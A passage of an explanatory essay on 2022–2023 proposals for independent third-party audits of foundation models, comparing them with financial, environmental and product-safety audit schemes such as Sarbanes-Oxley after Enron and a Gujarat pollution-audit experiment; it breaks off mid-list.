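# Independent third-party audits for foundation models: the 2022–2023 proposals and what they borrowed

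## What a third-party audit is, and why outsiders were wanted for AI

In an audit, an auditor checks a product or an organisation against stated expectations and reports a conclusion. The company whose product or practices the auditor examines is the auditee. Accountants audit company books, inspectors audit nursing homes, and researchers have written about auditing algorithms since about 2014. A third-party audit is, roughly, one that an independent body carries out, and how independent that body has to be matters a lot.

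In 2022 and 2023 several groups of researchers proposed audits of this kind for AI, first for algorithmic systems in general and later for foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and other firms adapt to many uses. The most capable of these are called frontier models. The researchers borrowed most of the institutional design from financial, environmental and safety auditing, where there is at least some evidence about which arrangements work, and asked how it would fit software.

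### Who counts as an outsider

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini concluded in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that algorithmic audits "remain poorly defined" and that a company's claim to have had one is therefore hard to verify. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involves or is relevant to such audits, surveyed 152 respondents from that group and interviewed ten industry leaders.

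Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, define an audit narrowly: the auditor compares a product's actual behaviour with clearly articulated expectations, standards or claims. They distinguish this from an algorithmic impact assessment, a more open-ended exercise in which an organisation reflects on the consequences and trade-offs of deploying a system. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing more broadly, as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about the actions or properties of a model, company or procedure, and communicating the result to those concerned. Because this definition includes independence, a strict reading makes "internal audit" close to a contradiction, though the paper still uses the phrase.

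Raji and colleagues sort audits by who performs them, following a convention from quality management:

- A company performs a first-party audit on its own products. Many of the AI ethics teams inside technology firms do this kind of work.
- A party to a contract with the company, or someone whom that party hires, performs a second-party audit, usually to see whether the company has kept to the terms. A public body that buys facial recognition software might commission one to look for bias.
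- An "ostensibly independent" body, engaged for the purpose, performs a third-party audit, typically against standards that exist beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration does so when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool goes on sale.

They also distinguish internal from external oversight across this list. Oversight is internal when the overseer is employed by or has a contract with the auditee, and external otherwise.

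The two schemes can classify a hired consultant differently. In 2018 Facebook engaged Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit organisation, to assess the human rights impact of Facebook's entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit because Facebook engaged a separate organisation specifically to do the work. But Facebook was also the client, so the assessment was internal oversight on their own test of contractual ties. They concede that a consultant hired by the company may count as "third party" without being "external", because the company pays.

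Other writers classify the same consultant differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on the European Union's rules, treats contractors who sell audits to the developer, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second-party auditors. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) counts anyone the developer does not employ as external, which includes the consultant. So one consultant can be a second-party auditor, a third-party auditor, an insider or an outsider, depending on the text. The dispute also matters commercially. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field shaped in large part by traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital, and asks whose vision of auditing researchers have in mind when they use the word.

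Raji and colleagues focus on the arrangement between auditor and auditee rather than the audit's label. They argue that a third-party audit may be impossible to tell apart from a first-party one if the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and need do little with the result. On this view, independence means freedom from the auditee's influence at each of those points.

Under this convention, journalists, academics and campaign groups who investigate a system uninvited do not, strictly speaking, perform audits, because nobody engaged them, even though their work led to the call for third-party auditing.

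### What the official tests had missed

The best-known piece of that work is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of whether software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph works equally well on everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the existing collections of test photographs could not settle this. One of the two they examined came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which had designed it to be geographically diverse. Of its 500 subjects, 79.6% had lighter skin, and only 4.4%, about 22 people, were women with darker skin.

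They therefore built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for their high share of women in parliament and for skin tones at opposite ends of the range. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. They then ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

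| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A vendor might have advertised the figures in the first column, but they don't show how unevenly the errors fell. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and at least 61% of each product's errors. Image quality could have explained this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of good and consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on that subset were on darker-skinned women.

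The two researchers needed no permission or inside access for this, because all three companies sold the feature to the public and offered demonstrations of it. The companies' own documentation reported no results on existing gender benchmarks. Retellings leave out that Gebru's affiliation on the paper is Microsoft Research, so by employment she was not an outsider to one of the three companies audited.

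Raji and colleagues use *Gender Shades* to show that official testing had failed. They write that NIST had regularly tested face recognition vendors for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and began to do so only after the study. That is broadly right, but it treats two technologies as one. *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, which sorts a face into a category, while NIST tested face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the NIST report that measured the differences, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people had widely cited two gender classification studies, evidently including *Gender Shades*, against face recognition software that neither study had tested.

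NIST's 2015 evaluation of gender classification found that nine algorithms did worse on women's faces than on men's. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. The gap in NIST's testing was plainer for face recognition, where the agency did not investigate demographic differences in how algorithms identify people until its 2019 study, according to KERA News' *Federal Study Finds Race, Gender Affect Face-Scanning Tech*.

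When NIST did look, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from government files, a scale no pair of academics could match. In one-to-one matching, the kind that unlocks a phone, NIST reported more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100 depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. Grother and colleagues name the gender studies among their motives, alongside earlier work on face recognition itself. Outsiders with a small, well-designed test seem to have helped push NIST into asking a question it had not asked. The episode supports having both outside and official testers, though it does not show that outsiders are better testers in general.

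### Why company-run checks seemed insufficient

Lawmakers were meanwhile writing audits into bills. Raji and colleagues object that most of these proposals envisioned checks that the audited organization commissions, pays for and controls. Their examples include the European Union's data protection regulation, the US Algorithmic Accountability Act (a bill that would require companies to assess the impact of their own automated decisions) and a New York City rule on hiring software.

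The New York example is weaker than the others. Mökander and colleagues describe the city's Local Law 144 as requiring independent audits, and Raji and colleagues themselves quote the proposal's demand for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". They object that the council did not specify how to select or vet this auditor. The broader objection still stands in a milder form, because legislators either left auditing to the company or called for independence without defining it.

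Raji and colleagues think this is inadequate for several reasons. Insiders work from the company's principles and legal exposure, but the people a system affects may be neither customers nor users. A firm that sells policing software, for example, attends to what the police want, but the neighbourhoods they patrol may expect something quite different. Insiders also tend to focus on problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter and Facebook of concentrating on statistical fairness and paying less attention to privacy and misinformation, which are harder to formalise.

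Companies also have a conflict of interest when they review their own AI. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later became critical to its product plans. According to press reports, Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. Hiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem if the client controls publication, as happened with an audit of the hiring software company HireVue.

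These well-known cases were chosen to make a point. They show that a company can bury an inconvenient finding, but not how often companies do. Raji and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on internal audits alone, and a handful of bad cases is reasonable support for that claim. They say they do not want internal audits abolished.

A company can also use an outsider's method to advertise its own product. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition built on photographs scraped from the internet, announced that it was 100% accurate across all demographic groups according to the methodology of the American Civil Liberties Union. The test did not cover the ethical and legal questions about how the company got the photographs.

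### From hiring tools to frontier models

*Outsider Oversight*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford, appeared in August 2022 at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Oxford. It covers algorithmic systems that had caused scandals by then, mainly in the United States, including hiring tools, housing adverts on Facebook and facial recognition. It compares existing audit regimes on five design features, from the choice of target to what happens after the audit, and collects the empirical evidence on each.

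Chatbots changed what auditors had to examine. An auditor can check whether a hiring tool does its one job fairly, but a language model has no single job, and its developer may not know what other firms will build on it. In a 2023 paper written with systems such as GPT-3 and PaLM in mind, Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi responded by proposing audits at three levels, of the developer, the model and the applications.

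Mökander and colleagues hold that language models need external audits, because internal auditors may collude with the developer and executives can ignore advice that threatens the business. But they also want the developer to cooperate, since it has the expertise and controls access. They contrast these collaborative audits, which aim to give assurance, with adversarial ones, which aim to expose harm without privileged access. *Gender Shades* was an adversarial audit. Mökander and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope who should conduct the audits and how to make sure that anyone acts on them, which are the questions Raji and colleagues had focused on.

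Anderljung and colleagues take up these questions for frontier models in a November 2023 paper, which they presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Most of the ten authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They use "external scrutiny" to mean any examination of a model by people whom the developer does not employ. The term covers audits, outside research and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws.

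By then, fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included external red-teaming, and the British government had put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2022 the typical outsider was a critic whom the company had not invited, but a year later developers were increasingly inviting outsiders in. An invitation solves some problems of access but makes independence harder to secure.

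### Governance as an information problem

Anderljung and colleagues start from a premise that Raji and colleagues leave mostly implicit. Good governance, they argue, is in part an information problem. Users choose products, campaigners press for changes and legislators write rules, and all of them do it badly if they know only what the developer tells them. Reliable information is "far from sufficient", but it is hard to imagine safe medicines or aircraft without it. The information they want falls under three heads:

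- capabilities: what the model can do, including what it could do for someone who means harm;
- controllability: whether it reliably does what its users or developers intend;
- impacts: what effects it has on the world, such as disinformation or lost jobs.

Outsiders can supply this in two ways. They can verify what the developer claims, and they can find what the developer has missed.

Anderljung and colleagues argue for verification by analogy with tobacco. Cigarette companies, they write, had data showing that their products were harmful and concealed it for about fifty years, and AI developers will face similar incentives. Court findings support this history. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal court in Washington ruled against the industry in *United States v. Philip Morris*, finding that the companies had deceived the public, suppressed research and destroyed documents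 over more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The remedy included access for outsiders, with the court ordering the companies to go on publishing internal documents from smoking litigation for 15 years and to give the government detailed marketing data for ten, according to the summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006).

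It is less clear how far the tobacco precedent applies to auditing. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a study of the industry's part in scientific events, recounts how whistleblowers and lawsuits revealed what the companies knew. Auditors did not discover it. The industry also had outsiders working for it. It paid for research which claimed that tobacco does not cause cancer, and it ran an international programme of scientific consultants to shape opinion on second-hand smoke. Consultants are not employees, so the definition of external scrutiny would include such people unless it also required independence.

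According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to forestall binding rules. None of this proves that AI developers hide what they know, but it does show that companies with a similar incentive were able to do so for half a century when nobody outside could check.

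The stronger argument for outside audits of foundation models is that they can find flaws the developer missed. A language model might do a vast range of things, and nobody understands its inner workings well, so even a scrupulous developer will miss important flaws. People with other expertise and motives can help find them. A developer may also prefer not to look. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will miss things too, that a clean result can create a false sense of security, and that scrutiny achieves nothing unless it changes decisions.

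To make scrutiny worth having they set out six requirements, whose initials give the paper its usual name, ASPIRE:

- Access: scrutineers can use the model and see information about its development and use.
- Searching attitude: they hunt for unknown problems as well as running standard tests.
- Proportionality to the risks: a riskier model gets more scrutiny.
- Independence: the developer gives up some control over who examines the model and how.
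- Resources: scrutineers have enough time, money and computing power.
- Expertise: between them they know the many fields that a general-purpose model touches.

On independence, Anderljung and colleagues directly cite *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, and draw heavily on it. They use independence to cover how auditors are selected and paid, the scope and methods of audits, access, and what happens to the results. Raji and colleagues had treated most of these as separate features of an audit system, each with its own body of evidence.

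## The financial and safety audit systems the proposals drew on

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, in which companies account for anything from their carbon emissions to executive pay, was a popular precedent available to people calling for AI audits around 2021. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, suggested on a podcast in 2021 that outside watchdogs modelled on ESG might work better than regulation. Raji and colleagues quote him and disagree, arguing that ESG covers so much that the auditor has nothing definite to check, and a certificate risks becoming "cheap talk". They instead examined how a range of audit systems in finance, health, the environment and transport are designed, most of which have firmer rules.

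### Five design features

They describe an audit system by five features:

- Target and scope: how the system picks whom to audit, and against what criteria.
- Independence: how far the auditor can work without influence from people with a stake in the result. This depends mostly on who selects and pays the auditor, and on whether auditors must leave a client after some years, which is known as rotation.
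- Auditor privileges: special permissions and protections, such as access to confidential records or immunity from lawsuits.
- Professional standards: rules on how to conduct an audit and who may do so. Accreditation belongs here, meaning that an outside body has recognised the auditor as competent.
- Post-audit actions: what the auditor, the auditee or anyone else must do with the result, such as publishing it or repairing the fault.

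Arguments about auditing tend to focus on independence, so scope is easy to overlook. Raji and colleagues illustrate the problem of vague scope with a 2012 study of climate reporting by Robert Eccles and others. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, had issued guidance on climate reporting, but some companies still disclosed nothing, others used boilerplate, and others gave detailed figures on emissions and energy use. Even an honest and independent auditor could do little with such reports, because there was no common idea of what belonged in them. Financial auditors use the concept of materiality to concentrate on the items that matter most.

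For AI, Raji and colleagues suggest taking the audit question from existing law. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks the ban on disparate treatment in the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, rather than whether the platform is biased. This works well for a system with one job in a regulated market. It is much less clear which statute would supply the question for a general-purpose language model, and many of the things people worry about in such models are not illegal in themselves.

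### Thirteen schemes

Raji and colleagues then apply the five features to 13 existing schemes, mostly American. Two are first-party audits: the quality checks that software firms run on their own code, and a 1995 policy under which the Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility finds and reports itself. One is a second-party scheme, in which suppliers to confectionery makers are audited as part of the supply relationship. The remaining ten are third-party schemes, ordered roughly from those most like a company's own checks to those most like a government inspection. In six of these, the auditee picks and pays private auditors. Government agencies run the other four.

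The table compares six of the third-party schemes. It mentions the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which lets a manufacturer satisfy the regulators of several countries with one audit, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

| Scheme | Who undergoes an audit | Who picks and pays the auditor | Rotation | What the auditor can examine | Accreditation | What follows |
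|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (Sarbanes-Oxley Act) | All listed companies, yearly | The company | Yes, of the lead partner | Premises, financial statements, governance arrangements | Yes, through the PCAOB | Recommendations; public report |
| Medical devices (MDSAP) | Manufacturers in the programme, yearly | The manufacturer | No | Premises, documents | Yes | Recommendations |
| Greenhouse gas reports (California) | All companies that must report, yearly | The company | Yes | Premises, emissions and product data, staff interviews | Yes, by the state's Air Resources Board | Public disclosure |
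| Organic labels | All farms and businesses that use the label | The farm or business | No | Premises | Yes | Recommendations |
| Children's toys | All toys for children of 12 or under | The manufacturer | No | The toy itself, in a laboratory | Yes | Recommendations |
| Nursing homes | All homes in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, yearly | The regulator | No | Premises, clinical records, surveys, interviews | No; state agencies inspect | Recommendations; public disclosure |

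Raji and colleagues' tables contain a few small errors. The main table shows no public disclosure for financial audits, yet they write that anyone can look up audit reports in EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings. It also doesn't mark medical device audits as recurring, although the appendix describes them as annual. The appendix appears to swap two descriptions, putting the Federal Communications Commission's checks on telephones and similar products under the name of the drug regulator's safety database, and vice versa. These errors don't affect the patterns that Raji and colleagues draw from the survey.

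Raji and colleagues place most weight on access. All 13 schemes give auditors some way to get information that the public cannot see, whether by entering a factory, reading patients' records or interviewing staff. Outsiders who examined AI products usually had no such access. Raji and colleagues call this the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing, and they reject trade secrecy as an excuse because companies in these other fields have secrets too.

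All six schemes in which the auditee picks and pays a third-party auditor also have accreditation, and none of the four government-run schemes do. This makes sense if accreditation substitutes for accountability to a public agency. A state inspector of nursing homes already has that accountability, but a private laboratory that depends on toy makers' fees answers to the toy makers unless somebody else can take away its right to test.

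Only the financial and Californian schemes require auditors to rotate. The financial rule applies only to the individual partner in charge, so the accounting firm may keep the client indefinitely.

Half of the ten third-party schemes audit everyone the rules cover. Government inspectors more often wait for a complaint or a sign of risk, which Raji and colleagues attribute to limited staff. Nursing homes are the exception among the government schemes. They are inspected every year, and more often if they perform badly.

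Raji and colleagues chose the cases themselves, call the selection incomplete, and largely confine it to the United States. The table also shows what the rules provide, not whether the schemes work. The six-out-of-six result is good evidence that American regulators dislike leaving hired auditors unsupervised, but there is less research on whether accreditation makes auditors any better.

### How an outside audit becomes self-assessment

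In most of these third-party schemes, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues warn that such an audit may amount to a first-party one, but their warning applies only where the company also controls scope and access and the result has few consequences.

Toy testing shows why the conditions matter together. The toy maker chooses and pays the laboratory, but federal law determines which toys need a test, federal safety requirements determine what they must pass, and the laboratory must be accredited. Without such constraints, the company would in effect be checking its own product. If it set the tests, it could leave out the one its toy would fail. If it controlled access, it could submit a carefully made sample. If laboratories needed no accreditation, it could choose an undemanding one, and if nothing followed from the result, it could ignore a bad report.

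HireVue, a hiring software company, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled its scope. The auditors reviewed documentation for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The warning is still a deduction from how audits are designed. Raji and colleagues cite no study comparing what audits of this type find with what plain self-assessments find. They do have direct evidence on payment, from a field experiment in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them. They also concede that the features may depend on one another. Access, for example, may matter only when the auditor is independent. The most famous audit failure of recent decades illustrates this, because the auditor had plenty of access.

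### Enron and Arthur Andersen

On 16 October 2001 the American energy company Enron announced a third-quarter loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The share price plunged. The next day the SEC notified the company that it had opened an inquiry into Enron's use of separate entities kept off its books. According to Raji and colleagues, the company's reckless accounting had overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had every opportunity to examine its books.

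Enron also paid Andersen for consulting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fees as $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, and describes two ways this could compromise the audit. Andersen's consultants had helped design some of what its auditors had to judge, so a harsh audit would have criticised the firm's own work. The firm also rewarded people for keeping clients happy. A teaching case from Auburn University describes how these rewards developed. Consulting revenue at Andersen overtook audit revenue for the first time in 1984, and people who could bring in big accounts were often promoted ahead of colleagues who cared about audit quality.

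As the scandal unfolded, Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002), "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that nobody yet had enough information to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgment. His caution still applies, because the fees show a motive but not that Andersen acted on it. Raji and colleagues say only that the fees and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client are widely seen as having contributed.

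Andersen all but disappeared after it was prosecuted over its staff's destruction of documents relating to Enron. *Andersen's Fall From Grace*, an article in the Washington University Law Quarterly, examines why the government prosecuted despite warnings that an indictment would put the firm out of business. It points to the destroyed documents, Andersen's history of serious trouble with regulators and its refusal to admit guilt as a firm. Because the case was about destroying documents, it could not settle whether consulting money had corrupted the audit. The best-known lesson of Enron, that consulting money corrupts audits, therefore rests on inference from the incentives.

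### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose first title created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then the American accounting profession had largely supervised itself, and its own institute wrote the auditing standards. Now any firm that audits a listed company has to register with the board, which sets standards for auditing, quality control and independence. The board also inspects the firms' work, investigates suspected breaches and disciplines offenders. The SEC oversees the board.

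The next title deals with auditor independence. Section 201 bars an auditor from selling certain other services to a company whose accounts it audits. According to a textbook on Pressbooks, these include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, acting as the client's internal auditor, investment banking, and legal or expert work unconnected with the audit. Most of these would leave the auditor checking its own work. An auditor may sell services that aren't barred if the client's board approves them in advance.

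Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it to five years in those roles. The limit is meant to keep auditors from growing lenient with people they know well, though a long-serving auditor also understands the business better, and the research on rotation is mixed. Congress did not require companies to change accounting firms and asked only for a study of the idea. Auditors must also report to the client's audit committee, a group of board members, which gives them some independence from the executives whose figures they check.

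Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Act prohibits some practices and has a public body, the PCAOB, supervise auditors. Brundage and colleagues judge that this reduced some of the conflict between advising and auditing, but that auditors still depended on their clients. They cite repeated complaints from PCAOB inspectors that auditors neglect details, tick boxes and may miss the larger problem. They also cite the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company whose auditors failed to stop a fraud.

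Several of the schemes that AI researchers now study were responses to particular disasters. Brundage and colleagues recount that American regulators gained the power to approve drugs before sale only after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that they tightened the rules again after the thalidomide disaster. Raji and colleagues write that incidents with medical devices likewise led to MDSAP. Some features of these schemes may therefore address the disaster that prompted them rather than a general problem.

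### Two readings of the same scandal

The 2022 and 2023 proposals both cite *The Fall of Enron* by Healy and Palepu (2003), but they draw different lessons from it.

Raji and colleagues use financial auditing, under the heading of cross-selling, as an example of how auditors are lenient with clients who might buy other services from them. They treat the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as the solution to copy, and propose an audit oversight board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution that serves the public interest. The board would monitor auditors and set the expected scope and standards of their work. It could also decide whether to require auditor rotation, punish auditors who break the rules, and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. These powers closely match the first two titles of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, applied to technology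 firms instead of listed companies.

Anderljung and colleagues introduce their six ASPIRE requirements with Enron, as an example of scrutiny that failed. They blame poor independence and incentives, but also formulaic auditing standards and a lack of expertise and resources in the committee meant to oversee the auditor. Their framework therefore requires a searching attitude, to counter formulaic checks, and makes resources and expertise separate requirements.

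The two lessons conflict in one respect. A board that writes detailed standards makes audits comparable and bad auditors easier to catch. It can also encourage the box-ticking that Anderljung and colleagues object to and that PCAOB inspectors kept finding in financial audits after the reform. Raji and colleagues mention research on how strict standards lead to a compliance mentality, but their proposal still leans towards standards.

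Enron supports some ASPIRE requirements better than others. Andersen had enough money and accountants. The shortage that Anderljung and colleagues identify was in the committee above it, so Enron is better evidence for a capable overseer than for well-funded auditors. Healy and Palepu's question was also, on the whole, wider than that of either AI paper. They examined how the incentives and governance of the stock market's many intermediaries may have contributed to Enron's rise and fall. The auditor was one of several safeguards that failed, and reforming it would not have replaced the others.

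### Why these fields were chosen

Neither AI proposal gives a formal rule for choosing its comparisons. Anderljung and colleagues draw theirs from aviation, medicines, finance and nuclear power, while Raji and colleagues simply call their examples cognate schemes. Still, the fields are similar in ways that explain the choice.

In all of them the seller knows something that the buyer cannot check. A shopper cannot tell from a carrot how the farmer grew it, and a parent cannot measure the lead in a painted toy. The seller also gains by giving a flattering answer, so the buyer cannot rely on it. Anyone who wants to know how a language model behaves and has only the developer's description is in the same position.

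False information often harms people outside the transaction. Enron hired Andersen, but its shareholders relied on the audit and had no say in its terms. California's greenhouse gas rules address a clearer case. A factory's customers lose nothing when it understates its emissions, so they have no reason to complain, which is one justification for a law requiring the factory to hire a verifier. Policing software also affects people who did not buy it.

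The conditions don't all apply everywhere. An organic label mainly protects the person who pays for the product, so customer demand for the label gives farms a reason to undergo inspection. It is unclear whether AI customers would reward audits in this way. A bank that builds on a language model might well pay more for an audited one, but it would be paying for protection against errors that hurt the bank itself.

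### Comparisons added in 2026

Brundage and colleagues covered much of this ground again in January 2026. Their paper, which has more than 40 authors including Markus Anderljung, argues for rigorous audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Some of the authors work for organisations that would probably gain if such audits were required, among them METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and UL Solutions, which tests consumer products. This interest does not invalidate the paper's comparisons, which rest on their own evidence.

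The paper covers food, consumer products, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing and finance. Some of these examples support the older proposals. Farmers and dairies check milk, then processors do, then government samplers, so contamination that gets past one check will probably meet another. When a Chinese producer sold baby formula containing the chemical melamine in 2008, thousands of babies went to hospital, and Chinese consumers distrusted the whole domestic industry for at least a decade. Brundage and colleagues think that AI developers are similarly exposed to each other's failures. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves.

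Under the European Union's CE marking, manufacturers of many products declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. Brundage and colleagues consider this effective because manufacturers must test against agreed standards, keep the technical documentation and accept legal responsibility if a product proves unsafe, while authorities make spot checks and can order recalls. An accredited outside body must also assess riskier products. Self-assessment can apparently work where standards are settled and someone is held liable for a false declaration, but AI developers currently face neither condition to the same degree.

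Penetration testing, which does not appear in Raji and colleagues' survey, is perhaps the closest parallel to language model evaluation. A company hires skilled attackers to break into its computer systems under agreed rules. They look for weaknesses that no checklist mentions, combine small flaws into a serious attack, and show the company how they got in so that it can fix them. Both methods can show that defences are weak, but a failed attack does not show that they are strong, because a better-funded attacker might have succeeded.

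Brundage and colleagues borrow most from finance. They compare the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safety measures to the internal controls that an accountant examines. The public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues consider their record of detecting deliberate fraud weak. An AI audit modelled on finance would therefore be better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception, unless the auditors had unusually deep access.

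### Where the likeness to AI is weak

The older audit schemes differ most from audits of foundation models in their standards. Nearly every scheme in the 2022 survey has specific rules for what the auditor should look for. An accountant checking a revenue figure, for example, knows what counts as revenue. No comparable rules exist for how a language model should behave across all its uses. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that those who examine models are "better understood as scientists rather than auditors", because they have to discover what the model can do before anyone can say whether it is acceptable. If that is right, the institutional parts of the older schemes, such as who pays and who accredits, transfer more easily than the procedures do.

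AI systems also change faster than the things other auditors examine. An annual visit suits a farm, where practices mostly stay the same from month to month, but a developer can alter a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those stop being true, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews. Financial audits are only a partial model for this, since they report on a period that has already closed.

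Giving auditors access to a model also carries a different risk from letting accountants see a client's books. Leaked books harm the client, but criminals may be able to run a leaked model without any safeguards, and nobody can take it back. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want policymakers and developers to weigh wider access against security. This risk does not refute the argument that every other field gives its auditors privileged access, but it makes the terms of access harder to agree on than they were for toy makers.

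Finally, the older schemes had a long time to develop, and food inspectors, for example, can draw on more than a century of research into what makes people ill. Brundage and colleagues believe AI needs a similar or greater investment in assurance methods over a far shorter period, and they concede that the auditing they have in mind did not yet exist when they wrote.

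## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most private audit schemes, the auditee hires the auditor, so the auditor's income depends on the company it judges. Raji and colleagues conclude that auditees should ideally neither select nor pay their auditors. This part of their argument is better supported than most, and the evidence includes a randomised experiment.

### How the conflict of interest works

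An auditor that finds a serious fault may lose the client by reporting it, or may face a penalty for playing it down if anyone finds out.

In a hypothetical case, an audit firm expects to earn $10 million in future fees from an AI developer. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing this client by 40 percentage points, which would cost the firm $4 million on average. If the firm writes a soft report and a regulator discovers it, the firm pays a $10 million penalty. But the regulator discovers only one soft report in ten, so the expected penalty is $1 million. A firm that considers only money would write the soft report, because it would be $3 million better off on average.

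In general, such a firm reports honestly only when

chance of detection × penalty > added chance of losing the client × future fees.

For the two sides to balance with these numbers, the regulator would have to catch 40% of soft reports or raise the penalty to $40 million. The table shows what happens under other arrangements, also using invented figures.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected penalty for a soft report | What pays better |
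|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4m | $1m | Soft report |
| The regulator detects 50% of soft reports | $4m | $5m | Harsh report |
| The client cannot replace the auditor | $0 | $1m | Harsh report |
| A common fund pays the fees, but the client still chooses the auditor | $4m | $1m | Soft report |
| Detection is 50%, but the firm also hopes to sell the client $10m of consulting | $8m | $5m | Soft report |

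The fourth row suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, although people usually describe the problem as one of payment. If the client can still choose a different auditor, it makes little difference who pays the fee.

These calculations leave out several factors. An auditor that nobody can dismiss has no reason to flatter the client, but it also has little reason to work hard, and the client may still offer a bribe. Reputation can give auditors a reason to be strict if investors or customers trust strict auditors more and clients therefore pay extra for them. Max Bazerman and others have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, changing the incentives might do little.

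### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing auditors' incentives works. The researchers ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

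On paper the scheme had strong safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Gujarat therefore already had accreditation and a stricter form of rotation than American financial auditing, where only the partners rotate. These safeguards made little difference, and the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it mostly gave them only a token review. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (around $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

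The sample was every plant subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, 473 in all and most of them textile factories. By lot, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 went into a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
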